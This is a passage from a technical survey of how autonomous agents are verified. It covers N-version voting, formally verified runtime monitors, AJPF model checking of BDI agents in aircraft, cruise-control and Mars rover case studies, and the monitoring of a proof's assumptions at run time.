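The failure rates in the reply show that voting helped. The last column gives the probability that at least two out of three versions fail, which is about 3*p*² if each fails independently with probability *p*.

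| Experiment | One version | Three versions voting | Three versions, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | about 0.0000015 |
| NASA | 0.006 | 0.0002 | about 0.0001 |

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting cut failures by a factor of about 17, compared with several hundred if the programs had failed independently. The shortfall in NASA's experiment was much smaller. So how much shared faults reduce the benefit of voting varies widely, and nobody can calculate it from the reliability of the individual programs. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their particular problem, and that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

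*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the report on the NASA experiment, contrasts software with hardware, whose failures from physical wear can be independent. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design mistakes, and people tend to find the same parts of a problem hard. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), cheap code from language models has revived interest in writing many versions. If one model writes all of them, shared mistakes seem likely, and a similar worry applies when a model judges its own output.

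Engineers can also design a monitor to be independent of the software it checks. Goodloe argues in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, a 2016 NASA paper, that a memory leak or numerical overflow in the main software should not disable the monitor. His group's monitoring framework, Copilot, can run monitors on the same computer as the software they observe but in a separate partition, where the operating system protects their memory and processor time. If the monitor and the software share a false belief, a partition does not help, and the monitor needs different evidence, such as its own heat sensor.

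### Who checks the monitor

A monitor is also software, so it needs checking too, as would a second monitor built to check the first. The usual solution is to make the monitor simple enough for engineers to prove it correct, even when the agent is far too complicated for that. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* notes that most monitoring tools in use have no such proof.

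VeriMon, a monitor from ETH Zürich, is formally verified. *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Joshua Schneider, Basin and colleagues, 2019) describes how it was built. Metric first-order temporal logic adds time limits and data to temporal logic, so a rule can require, for example, that every request be followed one or two seconds later by a confirmation with the same number. Suppose requests 7 and 8 arrive at second 1, a confirmation of 7 at second 2, and a confirmation of 8 at second 5. VeriMon reports a violation for request 8 only when the event at second 5 arrives, because until then a confirmation in time was still possible.

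Schneider and colleagues proved that every violation VeriMon reports is real, and that VeriMon eventually reports every violation that later events cannot undo. The proof covers all formulas in a large fragment of the logic. It uses an invariant, a statement about how the monitor's stored tables relate to the events so far. They showed that the invariant holds at the start and remains true after each new event.

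VeriMon is a verified monitor whose definitions and proofs, about 3,000 lines in all, were written in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which then generated the running code. On one non-trivial formula, VeriMon handled about 4,000 events per second, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly, the unverified monitor it was modelled on.

VeriMon's developers also compared it with two unverified monitors, MonPoly and DejaVu, on thousands of random formulas and traces. The tests revealed two bugs in MonPoly. One made it report a violation at a position beyond the end of the trace. The other, in heavily optimised code, gave wrong results for a certain pattern of formula. DejaVu's discrepancies were milder, and one followed from a choice its developers had documented. Basin, Dardinier and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, later proved a faster version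 of VeriMon correct for a richer logic.

The regress stops at Isabelle's kernel, a small program that checks every proof. The kernel checks one given proof at a time, so it does not need a general proof of its own soundness, which Löb's theorem rules out. People still have to trust the kernel and the logic it implements. They also have to trust the parsers that VeriMon reuses from MonPoly, the roughly 130 lines of unverified code that connect those parsers to the verified part, and the compiler and hardware.

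### What engineers still have to trust

A monitor proved to follow its specification will follow it even if the specification is wrong. Goodloe's example is a self-driving car that must not hit a pedestrian. The rule "Keep five metres from any object in the vehicle's path" is precise, but it may not be what the safety expert meant. *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees* examined monitor specifications based on interviews with aviation experts and found them prone to errors, which formal verification could catch.

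One way to find errors in a specification is to prove simple properties that any correct version should have. Goodloe's group did this for a rule that keeps aircraft five nautical miles apart. They proved, for instance, that the rule gives the same answer when the relative position and velocity are both reversed, as happens when the two aircraft swap roles. A specification with the wrong distance could still pass this test.

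The monitor also depends on its sensors. Copilot samples the state of a program at intervals, so it misses any change that appears and reverses between two samples. Checking the aircraft rule requires the other aircraft's position and speed, which arrive by radio. Goodloe's group has used redundant sensors with majority voting to tolerate one faulty sensor, but this again assumes that most of the sensors don't share the fault.

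Events can also be lost, corrupted, repeated or reordered on the way to the monitor. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, mention that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that lost telemetry from drones has forced engineers to adjust monitors by hand. They define a logic for determining which properties survive each kind of noise. The drone's return rule survives reordering because a landing still appears somewhere in the trace, but the clearance rule does not survive it. If the drone enters the zone just before it receives clearance and the two messages swap places, even a perfectly verified monitor will report that the drone obeyed.

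## Proofs about an agent's decisions before deployment

An agent is a program, and if it is small enough, engineers can prove facts about its decisions before anyone switches it on. A typical example is a proof that the rubble robot never intends to lift while it believes someone is underneath. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues, many of them at the University of Liverpool, have done much of the work on such proofs. They use Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents, and AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a model checker that can check Gwendolen programs directly. Both are part of a free software package called MCAPL (Model Checking Agent Programming Languages).

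### How AJPF checks a program

A Gwendolen programmer gives the agent some initial beliefs and a library of plans. Each plan has the form *event : guard <- deeds*. This one comes from an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft:

*+!missionComplete : {B flightPhase(unknown), not B connectionOk} <- send(env, connect)*

When the agent acquires the goal of completing its mission, it sends the message "connect" to its environment if it believes that its flight phase is unknown and does not believe that it has a connection.

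AJPF runs the agent's program itself, whereas many model checkers require an engineer to first build a simplified model of the program, which may differ from the real code. AJPF can do this because Gwendolen runs on Java, and AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a NASA tool with a modified Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point in an execution and try a different path.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. Engineers replace its sensors with a few lines of code that report, at random, either a survivor or nothing. The check then goes as follows:

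1. AJPF runs the agent until it reaches a random choice.
2. It stores the current state, takes one branch (a survivor, say) and carries on to the next choice.
3. When a branch ends, or leads to a state that AJPF has already visited, AJPF goes back to a choice with an untried branch.
4. AJPF tests the property as it goes. If the property fails, it stops and prints the steps that led there.
5. If it runs out of branches without a failure, the property holds in every execution.

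"Eventually" properties are harder to check because no single state violates them. A program with finitely many states can run forever only by repeating a state, so a model checker can search for a loop in which the required event never happens. A model checker can therefore find a violation of the drone's return rule, which a monitor cannot do.

Checking the real program is slow. Webster, Cameron and colleagues report in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* that ordinary model checkers finish in seconds, while program checkers can take minutes, hours or days. The number of executions grows exponentially with the number of branching points.

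### Proving beliefs instead of facts

AJPF's property language adds operators to linear temporal logic. *B* means that the agent believes something, *G* that it has a goal, *I* that it intends something, and *A* that it performs an action. For the search robot, Fisher, Dennis and Webster verified:

*always ( B can leave → (B found or B area empty) )*

The robot never believes that it can leave unless it also believes that it has found a person or that the area is empty. This property holds even when the robot is wrong, for instance when a survivor lies under rubble where the sensors can't detect them. If engineers also assume that the sensors detect every survivor, they can deduce that the robot will either find the person or be in an area that really is empty.

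In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) describe their general approach as replacing *always not bad* with *always B not bad*, where B means "the agent believes". They do this because a detailed model of the world can contain assumptions that users, and even the modellers, overlook. AJPF instead gives the agent every combination of perceptions it could receive, so the result holds whatever happens in the world. Engineers then state any assumptions about the world separately.

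The formula that Dennis and colleagues print, *always B not bad*, requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. A programmer could meet that requirement by writing the belief into the program at the start. Their gloss, "the agent never believes that something bad happens", describes a weaker requirement, *always not B bad*, which an agent with no sensors would meet. In both cases, the usefulness of the proof is limited by the process that gives the agent its beliefs.

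Some properties cannot be proved even when they are stated in terms of the agent's beliefs. Fisher, Dennis and Webster could not prove that a satellite meant to stay on a set path always believes it is on that path, because something may knock it off. They could prove that if it notices it is off the path, it will form an intention to return. Failed attempts at a proof were also useful. One showed that if a request to move elsewhere arrived while the satellite was dealing with a broken fuel line, the agent could try to reach two places at once.

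### The head-on rule

Webster and colleagues describe the most detailed case. Their aircraft, VEC123, was a virtual prototype flown only in a simulator. Its agent, the Executive, polls seven subsystems in turn, including air traffic control, a fuel gauge, a route planner and a sensor that detects other aircraft. It uses their data to choose a flight phase, such as taxiing, cruise or "emergency avoid", and a separate flight control system operates the controls.

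The group wrote 23 properties for the Executive. Some came from the UK's Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice expected of a competent pilot. Some properties would be too obvious to mention to a human. For example, the Executive should stop trying to complete a mission once it believes the mission is complete.

Under the Rules of the Air, when two aircraft approach each other head-on and there is a danger of collision, each must turn right. The formula for this rule is:

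*always ( B intruderAircraft → eventually B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid) )*

AJPF found that the Executive satisfies the property. In every execution that the checker explored, if the Executive believes that an intruder is on a collision course, it later believes that it has put the aircraft into the emergency-avoid phase.

The formula does not mention turning right. Webster and colleagues consider it an adequate translation because, once the Executive selects that phase, the planner will calculate a route to the right around the intruder. They use the same formula for two more rules, one making the commander responsible for taking all possible measures to avoid a collision and the other forbidding flying dangerously close to other aircraft. They argue that changing phase is the only thing the Executive can do about an intruder. That is true of this design, but it means that a single formula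 represents three rules that a human pilot could break separately. For an earlier version of the agent, Fisher, Dennis and Webster report a formula that did include the direction: *always ( B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right) )*.

The proof also does not show that the evasive manoeuvre works. That depends on the sensor detecting the intruder, the planner finding a route that clears it, and the flight control system following the route, all of which Webster and colleagues assume. They cite an earlier report by the group, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, on how model checking can deal with inaccurate sensors. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, an Executive that changed phase ten minutes after detecting the intruder would also satisfy the formula, though the aircraft might have collided by then.

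### How close the aircraft came

Webster and colleagues built a second model to deal with actual distances, in which both aircraft have positions, headings and speeds. The intruder flies straight at VEC123 at the same altitude and never changes course. The formula *always not B separationUnsafe* expresses the rule that an aircraft must not fly within 500 feet of another. The Executive acquires the belief "separationUnsafe" exactly when the distance falls below 500 feet, so the belief is always accurate within the model.

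With the sensor's range fixed at 20,000 feet, the model has only one execution, and the group admit that checking it closely resembles running a test. They then used AJPF to check ranges from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the property held in all of the roughly one thousand cases.

At a range of 20,000 feet, the closest approach in the model was 1,129 feet. In the flight simulator, the same manoeuvre brought the aircraft within 820 feet of each other. A likely reason was that the model's aircraft changed heading instantly, while the simulator's turned at 0.83 degrees per second. Adding the turn rate to the model reduced the closest approach to 929 feet, and a second check still found no violation.

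Both versions of the model made the manoeuvre look safer than it was in the simulator. With a limit of 500 feet, this did not change the verdict at that range. But if the limit had been 1,000 feet, the first version would have passed a manoeuvre that failed in the simulator.

A more realistic model of the environment can make a check less thorough. In a crude model, the sensor reports either "intruder" or "no intruder", and the model checker AJPF tries both. In a detailed model, the simulated traffic might never approach head-on, so the checker would never run the part of the program that handles head-on approaches. Webster and colleagues suggest using several models with different levels of detail.

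### A bug that the simulator missed

The Executive should delete each fuel reading after using it. Otherwise it may hold two readings at once and approve a route for which it has too little fuel. The corresponding property is that whenever the Executive believes it has a certain fuel level, it eventually stops believing this.

AJPF explored 28 states and found a violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds. The group reran the check with detailed output and found that the aircraft had landed and parked at Sumburgh airport with a fuel reading of 200 litres still in its memory. The program requested fuel readings at three points in the mission but deleted them at only two. After the group added the missing deletion, the same check passed. It covered 365 states in 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds, or about 20 seconds per state.

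Simulated flights had not exposed the bug because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. An exhaustive check can find errors that testing misses, and in this case it found the leftover belief even though the belief had not yet caused any visible harm. The case also shows how much computation such a check can require, even for a modest agent.

### Choosing the least bad option

Every option open to an aircraft making an emergency landing may break some rule. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues extended an agent for an unmanned aircraft to compare its possible plans and carry out the most ethical one. They verified that their prototype behaves unethically only when no available plan is more ethical.

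The comparison needs an ordering of duties. Suppose the order is to avoid harming people, then animals, then property, and the aircraft can reach a busy road, a field of cattle or a car park full of empty cars. A simple rule compares the plans by the most serious duty that each one breaks. The agent then chooses the car park, or the cattle if the car park is out of range. The property to prove is that whenever the agent carries out a plan, no available plan has a less serious worst breach. A model checker can test this by giving the agent every combination of landing sites. (Researchers have also proved properties of a robot with ranked rules in the style of Asimov's laws.)

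Such a proof depends on the ordering and on the predicted outcome of each plan. A strict ordering does not account for probability, so a small risk of bruising one person outweighs the certain death of a whole herd. Fisher, Dennis and Webster wanted to extend their method to probabilities to prove that an agent never picks an action it believes is more likely to end badly than its alternatives.

Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, report a similar property for a simulated taxi on a grid. When a collision is unavoidable, the taxi should steer towards an obstacle that will cause low damage if there is one, and otherwise towards one that will cause moderate damage. AJPF verified this for one ride and three fixed obstacles, exploring 25,465 states to a depth of 444. The grid has no pedestrians, but on a real street the same rule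 could favour hitting a pedestrian over a wall, because it counts only damage to the taxi.

There is no settled method for choosing these properties. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, a 2016 paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, acknowledges that there is no obvious way to implement human ethical understanding in a computer. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, by Dennis and Fisher (2024), treats what a machine ethics system should satisfy as an open question. It argues that asking the people affected about their values is not enough to guarantee a correct system, and that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution.

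### Whether the reasons are the right ones

Fisher, Dennis and Webster write that their framework lets them verify both what an agent chooses and why, so they can show that it decides for the right reasons. They use this to distinguish accidental from deliberate harm. They consider a robot "innocent" if it hurts someone because its beliefs were inaccurate, but not if it knew of the danger and went ahead.

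The head-on formula can't support that claim by itself. An Executive that went into the emergency-avoid phase every few minutes, with or without an intruder, would satisfy it. The formula only requires the new phase to come after the belief, not to be caused by it.

The rule on taxiing provides better support. An aircraft may not taxi without permission, and the formula is *always ( B taxying → B taxiClearanceGiven )*. The executions that AJPF explores include those in which permission never arrives, and the Executive doesn't taxi in any of them. This shows that the Executive must believe it has clearance before it taxis. For the head-on rule, engineers could add a similar formula under which the Executive never enters the emergency-avoid phase unless it believes there is an intruder or another listed hazard. Together, the two formulas would come close to what people mean by a reason.

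Even then, "intruderAircraft" is only a label in the agent's memory. If a technician connected it to a sensor that detects clouds, every proof would still hold. The test for innocence has a similar weakness, because an agent programmed with no way to represent pedestrians would count as innocent whenever it hit one. So these proofs can show that an agent's decisions depend on its stored beliefs as its engineers specified, but not that those beliefs are good grounds for the decisions. Regulators still get less assurance about a human pilot, because a safety case usually assumes that the pilot has good intentions.

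### Combining proof with simulation and physical tests

Bruce Edmonds and Joanna Bryson object that formal design methods are insufficient for complex systems. Rice's theorem partly supports this objection, since it rules out a general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program behaves as specified. AJPF avoids this limit by checking particular programs with a limited number of states, but a check that takes two hours for 365 states will not scale to very complicated programs. The objection is harder to answer when many agents interact with each other and with people, because the behaviour that causes trouble may be something nobody thought to specify.

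One partial answer is to check the agents separately. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a team in which one robot finds survivors and another lifts rubble off them. They verified that if the lifter receives a message that the searcher has found someone, it will eventually believe that the person is free. This holds only if, whenever the lifter intends to free someone, it eventually believes that the rubble is clear. Engineers can combine such results with assumptions about communication between the robots. Checking agents separately keeps each check small, but it can't reveal an interaction that the assumptions leave out.

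Fisher, Dennis and Webster reply more broadly that nobody needs to prove everything. They would use proof for the agent's choices, mathematical analysis and simulation for the continuous control systems, and physical tests for the hardware in its real surroundings. They thus accept that proof alone is insufficient, but how much it contributes remains in dispute.

Engineers can also apply several methods to the same behaviour and compare the results, which is called corroborative verification. When the results disagree, at least one method contains a mistake, and the engineers can look for it. In the VEC123 study, the simulator exposed the unrealistic turns in the model, and the model checker found the fuel bug that the simulator had missed. The study did not use a physical aircraft, so it is evidence only for combining proof with simulation.

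Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share assumptions, just as program versions with shared faults fail together. Webster and colleagues built their distance model from a recording of the simulated manoeuvre. Both the model and the simulator used a simple proximity sensor and a single intruder that never reacted. If a real sensor missed small aircraft, neither method would show it.

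Luckcuck and colleagues propose an architecture for nuclear sites that builds in this division of labour. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions so that engineers can verify them, and machine learning handles only narrower jobs such as classifying camera images. They name Gwendolen and AJPF as suitable tools, and suggest translating the verified properties into ordinary language so that people without formal training can judge whether these match the requirements. The design is still abstract, so it is evidence of what researchers recommend rather than what nuclear operators do. They expect the architecture to suit systems that learn new plans as well. But a proof covers only the plans the agent had when the checker ran, so engineers would have to repeat the check whenever the agent learned a new one.

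## Case studies of checking a proof's assumptions at run time

A model checker that tries every combination of perceptions produces a proof that holds in any surroundings, but the number of combinations grows quickly as perceptions are added. For example, one cruise-control agent perceives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. Each can be true or false, so the checker must try 16 combinations each time the agent reads its sensors. If engineers assume that the driver never brakes and accelerates at once, they can drop four.

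Suppose, though, that the software fails when a driver presses both pedals at once. The model checker never tries that combination, so the proof succeeds even though a panicking driver could cause the failure. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* to explain why engineers should keep monitoring an assumption after a proof has relied on it. Their method gives the same written assumption to the model checker before deployment and to a monitor afterwards.

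### One description for the proof and the monitor

The assumptions are written as trace expressions, a notation for sets of event sequences. An event here is a belief arriving from the sensors, a belief being withdrawn, or an action by the agent. Operators can put events in sequence, make them alternatives, or interleave them in any order, and a filter excludes events irrelevant to a given assumption. An expression can refer to itself, so a short one can describe behaviour that never ends.

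To use an expression as a monitor, software reads the events one at a time. If the expression allows an event, the monitor moves to the expression for what may follow. Otherwise it reports an error. For the assumption "the driver accelerates only when it is safe", the monitor has three states:

| Current situation | Change the monitor accepts | Change it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Not safe, driver not accelerating | it becomes safe | the driver accelerates |
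| Safe, driver not accelerating | either belief changes | none |
| Safe, driver accelerating | the driver stops accelerating | it becomes unsafe |

The last row means that a driver can break the assumption just by keeping a foot on the accelerator when the car in front brakes. The monitor then reports an error.

A translator turns the same expression into Java code for AJPF, the model checker for agent programs. Each time the agent reads its sensors, the code gives the checker every set of perceptions that the assumption allows. It leaves out any set that contains "driver accelerates" without "safe".

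Early users found trace expressions promising but hard to write, so the 2021 study adds a small language called EAASL. It has three kinds of constraint, and a compiler turns them into trace expressions:

- *When* constraints link beliefs that must hold together: "when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe".
- *Before* constraints fix an order: "car believes driver_accelerates before believing at_speed_limit".
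- *Cause* constraints link an action to its effect, for example that the command to open a rover's mast makes the rover believe that the mast is open.

Engineers who write a model and a monitor separately can easily give them different assumptions. Generating both from a single description avoids this if both translations are correct. Ferrando and colleagues leave proving that to future work. They found that a generated model with no constraints had exactly as many states as one written by hand, which is reassuring but far from a proof.

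(Trace expressions can also describe patterns that linear temporal logic cannot, such as a rover that must leave exactly as many soil samples at its base as it collected. The case studies don't use this extra power.)

### The cruise-control study

The cruise-control agent tries to drive at the speed limit. The property to prove is that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking:

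*always ( B safe → always eventually ( B safe or B braking ) )*

The 2018 version of this study, in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues), assumes that the driver never uses both pedals together and accelerates only when it is safe. The 2021 version drops the pedal assumption and adds the assumption that the driver must accelerate at some point before the car reaches the speed limit. The table also includes the Mars rover study from the 2021 paper. The models differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

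| Study | Without assumptions | With assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 2018 | 4,906 states, 32 min 17 s | 1,677 states, 8 min 22 s |
| Cruise control, 2021 | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s |
| Curiosity rover, 2021 | out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 s |

The original agent satisfies the property with or without the assumptions. It lets the driver accelerate only when that is safe, and brakes in unsafe conditions even if the driver is trying to accelerate. Many people think an autonomous vehicle shouldn't override its driver, so Ferrando and colleagues removed these restrictions and ran the check again. The new agent satisfies the property only under the assumption that the driver never accelerates in unsafe conditions, because a driver who keeps accelerating can stop the car from ever braking. In a motorway simulator, the group could then cause a crash by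 accelerating in unsafe conditions, and the monitor logged an error when the unsafe acceleration began.

The assumption only saved computing time for the original agent, but for the modified agent it excluded the behaviour that led to the crash. The monitor would report the same error in both cars, although only the modified agent's car had lost its guarantee. Both papers acknowledge that a violation need not be dangerous (pressing both pedals might do no harm) and leave the problem of distinguishing dangerous violations from harmless ones to later work. Engineers can already solve part of this problem when it is feasible to check a property without the assumption as well, because a property that holds without the assumption can't become false when the assumption is broken.

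The 2021 monitor took about 0.5 milliseconds per event on average, which is quick enough for a car, and this time did not increase over traces of up to 500 events. But the monitor had no fallback attached in the experiment, so the results don't show whether an alarm at the moment of acceleration leaves enough time to prevent a collision. Neither paper reports a run in which a driver presses both pedals.

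### A mast that fails to open

The Mars study used a simulation of the Curiosity rover built from official data and NASA's 3D models. The real rover runs different software. A Gwendolen agent drove the simulated rover around four waypoints, opening and closing a camera mast and a robot arm along the way. The agent could receive eight beliefs from its environment, which gave 256 possible combinations at each step, and AJPF ran out of memory when checking all of them.

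Nine constraints made the check possible. Under them, the wheels, mast and arm had to be ready before the rover could finish a movement, neither the mast nor the arm could be both open and closed, and every command to open or close either one was assumed to succeed. AJPF then proved, among other properties, that whenever the rover believes it is at waypoint *a* with its mast open and its arm closed, it will eventually believe it is at waypoint *b* with its mast closed and its arm open.

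To test the monitor, the group made the simulated mast fail. The agent commanded the mast to open, but the belief that it was open never arrived. When the agent then commanded the wheels to turn, the monitor rejected the command because at that point it would accept only confirmation that the mast had opened. The monitor's average response time was 0.68 milliseconds per event.

The monitor detected the failure only because another event followed. The constraint has no deadline, so if the rover had waited for the mast, the monitor would not have detected the failure.

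The researchers wrote the constraint and then caused the failure that violated it, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not how many real failures it would catch. However, no proof was available for an agent this size without the assumptions.

### Self-certification and the broken antenna

Fisher and colleagues propose that the agent decide what the system does after an assumption has failed, in an approach they call self-certification. The system assesses whether it is still operating within the bounds under which a regulator certified it. They expect it to detect when it is leaving those bounds, or is about to, and to keep the problem from getting worse, but not to certify itself afresh.

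The agent draws on four models:

- The safety model contains the limits, assumptions and safeguards that engineers identified during certification.
- The self-model describes the system's components and their condition.
- The task model lists goals, tasks and schedules.
- The interaction model sets out how the system should communicate with people and what it should tell them.

The worked example is an unmanned aircraft that must report its flight status to a ground station at least once a second:

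*always ( within one second, send(flight status, user) )*

Because of the time limit, an ordinary monitor could report a violation after a second of silence. The self-model can provide an earlier warning. It contains this description of the antenna, where the double arrow means "if and only if":

*working(antenna) ↔ ( send(x, user) and receive(y, user) )*

Suppose that the antenna is damaged in flight:

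1. The aircraft's health monitoring detects the damage and updates the self-model.
2. The agent adds the belief that the antenna is not working.
3. A monitor attached to the safety model infers that the aircraft cannot send, so the reporting rule can no longer hold. It notifies the agent of a safety-critical communication failure.
4. The agent assesses how serious the failure is and chooses a response.

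In the mildest case, the antenna can no longer receive but can still transmit, so the aircraft can keep reporting and satisfy the rule. If the antenna can't transmit, the agent searches its self-model for another way to continue safely, which may mean reconfiguring some software. If there is none, it makes an emergency landing. In each case, the interaction model determines how the agent involves people.

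Step 3 infers more than the formula allows. A failed antenna implies only that the aircraft can't send *or* can't receive, so the monitor can't conclude that it can't send. The mistake is a cautious one, and the agent corrects it in step 4 when it considers whether the transmitter still works. Separate entries for sending and receiving would avoid the problem. The case also shows why one rule is not enough to choose a fallback. An aircraft that can only transmit still obeys the reporting rule, but its operator can no longer tell it to stop. At PACT level 4b, where the system acts unless a person objects, the operator therefore loses their only means of control.

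Fisher and colleagues propose this architecture and give an example, but they report no implementation. They plan to write the monitors by hand, because extracting them automatically from long, informal safety documents would be extremely complex. In *Monitoring Robotic Systems using CSP* (2020), Luckcuck worked by hand to turn the safety design documents for MASCOT, a remotely operated robotic system for work inside a nuclear reactor, into a formal model, which a tool called Varanus uses directly as a monitor. Writing the model revealed a point the documents had left underspecified.

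### Replacing an action that no longer works

The Curiosity monitor detected that a command had not had its expected effect. Stringer and colleagues want agents to compare the actual and expected effects of all their actions, and to repair their plans when an action stops working. The expected effects in the self-model can include limits on time and energy, so a journey between two waypoints counts as failed if it takes too long or uses too much power.

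A single failure may be a fluke, so the agent can first try the action again. The proposal gives each action a life cycle. An action starts as "functional", becomes "suspect" when it begins to fail, and ends as "deprecated" after repeated failures. In their example, a rover has to drive from waypoint A to waypoint B, collect a rock and analyse it at waypoint C, but something blocks the route. Once the agent has deprecated the movement action, it goes through these steps:

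1. An automated planner looks for existing actions that would achieve the same result, such as a different route.
2. If it finds none, or the new route costs too much time or energy, the agent uses machine learning to build a new description of what it can do.
3. The planner patches the plan with the replacement.
4. AJPF checks the patched plan against the safety properties, and the rover continues if it passes.

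Cardoso and colleagues have already implemented the search for replacement actions with a planner, but their method assumes that something else detects persistent failures. Stringer and colleagues point out that the ability to detect them did not yet exist, and their position paper sets out how to build it.

Their outline of the detection algorithm needs more work. The algorithm repeatedly compares expected and actual effects while an action is in progress, and declares failure as soon as they differ. Taken literally, it would declare every journey a failure at the start, because a rover that has just left A is not yet at B. The time and energy limits are a better test. The researchers also assume that every report the self-model receives is correct, so a faulty position sensor could lead the agent to give up on wheels that work.

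Stringer and colleagues warn against learning from failure where failure is dangerous, as with drones. A controlled stop would be safer there.

### Running a model checker during operation

To check a patched plan in the field, the system has to include a model checker that can run there. The LISA architecture (Limited Instruction Set Agent), from *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, was designed to allow this. It automatically translates the agent's program into a probabilistic model for PRISM, a model checker that calculates how likely an outcome is. Engineers can use the model before deployment, and the agent can use it while running to predict the results of its choices. For example, if it has two plans for reaching a waypoint, it could compare their chances of success. The paper illustrates this use with examples, and the accuracy of the predictions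 depends on the probabilities in the model.

A system could also re-verify its plans when it meets new rules. Suppose a delivery drone enters a region that bans low flight over schools. The agent would add the ban to its specification, use a model checker to test its stored plans against the ban, and withdraw any that failed. This too is only a proposal. Stringer and colleagues describe re-verification after a change in the agent's actions, not in the rules. Someone would still have to write the ban as a formula, and an agent that can't represent schools couldn't check it. Verification could also take too long. A parked rover can wait the 51 seconds that the Curiosity check took, but an aircraft in flight can't wait the nearly two hours that the corrected fuel check on the VEC123 agent would have required.

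In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta use model checking inside the monitor itself. Their monitor takes a model of the system and the property to check. After each observation, it checks the property only on the model's runs that fit the observations so far. Its verdicts "conditionally true", "conditionally false" and "inconclusive" match the three verdicts of an ordinary monitor, but apply only to these runs. A fourth verdict, "out of model", means that no run fits, so the system has departed from the model's assumptions.

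The example is a water heater. The temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater is on, up to 100, and falls by 10 to 20 degrees per step while it is off, down to zero. Once on, the heater stays on unless a fault occurs, and a fault switches it off permanently. The monitor can observe the temperature and the "on" command, but not the fault. The property is that whenever someone gives the "on" command, the water eventually reaches 100 degrees.

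If the command comes at 0 degrees and the next two readings are 20 and 10, an ordinary monitor has to return "inconclusive", because the water could still heat up later. But in the model, only a fault can make the temperature fall after the heater has come on, and a fault is permanent, so a monitor that uses the model returns "conditionally false". It can therefore detect a violation of a property that would otherwise be unmonitorable, like the drone's duty to keep reporting forever.

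The model also lets the monitor warn early, as the drone's stopping time did. Suppose the water has to reach 100 degrees within seven steps and is still below 40 after four. The remaining three steps can add at most 60 degrees, so the monitor can report the violation three steps in advance.

If the temperature jumped from 20 to 70 in one step, no run of the model would fit, and the verdict would be "out of model". But some false assumptions don't produce such a contradiction. If cold water leaked into the tank and cooled it from 20 to 10 degrees while the heater was working normally, the readings would look exactly like a fault. The monitor would return "conditionally false", even though the water might still boil.

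Cimatti and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called NuRV and tested it on random traces with 55 standard specification patterns, but not on a robot. For the three readings above, their fastest algorithm took about 0.9 seconds on a laptop. That is hundreds of times longer per event than the cruise-control monitor took, though the tasks and machines differ. They suggest that the method would suit systems that make observations infrequently, such as planetary explorers.

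### Assumptions nobody wrote down

The main objection to all these methods is that a monitor can detect violations only of assumptions that someone has written down. A drone's mission can fail unnoticed for this reason. Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues study drones whose controllers are generated automatically from a mission written in temporal logic, in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*. The method guarantees that the drone will achieve its goals if the assumptions hold. When an assumption fails, the drone may still complete its plan and land, leaving its operator to believe that the mission succeeded. They call this a silent mission failure.

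Many of the assumptions behind such a plan are implicit. In one mission, a drone searches for a target by photographing an area zone by zone. The plan treats a zone as searched once the drone has photographed it, which assumes that the picture covers the whole zone. If a gust tilts the drone as it takes the picture, part of the zone may be left out, and the drone could miss a lost hiker there.

The monitor checks that the drone stays near its target point and within about three degrees of level throughout each exposure, which can take several seconds on cheap hardware. It first smooths the position readings to reduce the effect of noise. It also measures how far the drone strays into any no-fly zone. After the flight, a searcher can use the log to decide which zones to search again. In other missions, a violation can trigger a new plan or an abort during the flight.

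Gorostiaga and colleagues demonstrated their approach in simulation and on a small commercial drone, whereas the cruise-control and Curiosity monitors have not been tried on real hardware. The tilt check is stricter than necessary and will sometimes flag a picture that did cover the zone. More importantly, the check exists only because an engineer realised that a tilted camera could spoil the search, and the monitor would miss a problem for which nobody had written a check, such as fog.

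Trace expressions partly address the objection because the monitor automatically covers every constraint that engineers used to shrink the model, so nobody can rely on one in the proof and forget to monitor it. Running the monitor during testing also helps, since it can expose bad assumptions while there is still time to correct them and repeat the proof.

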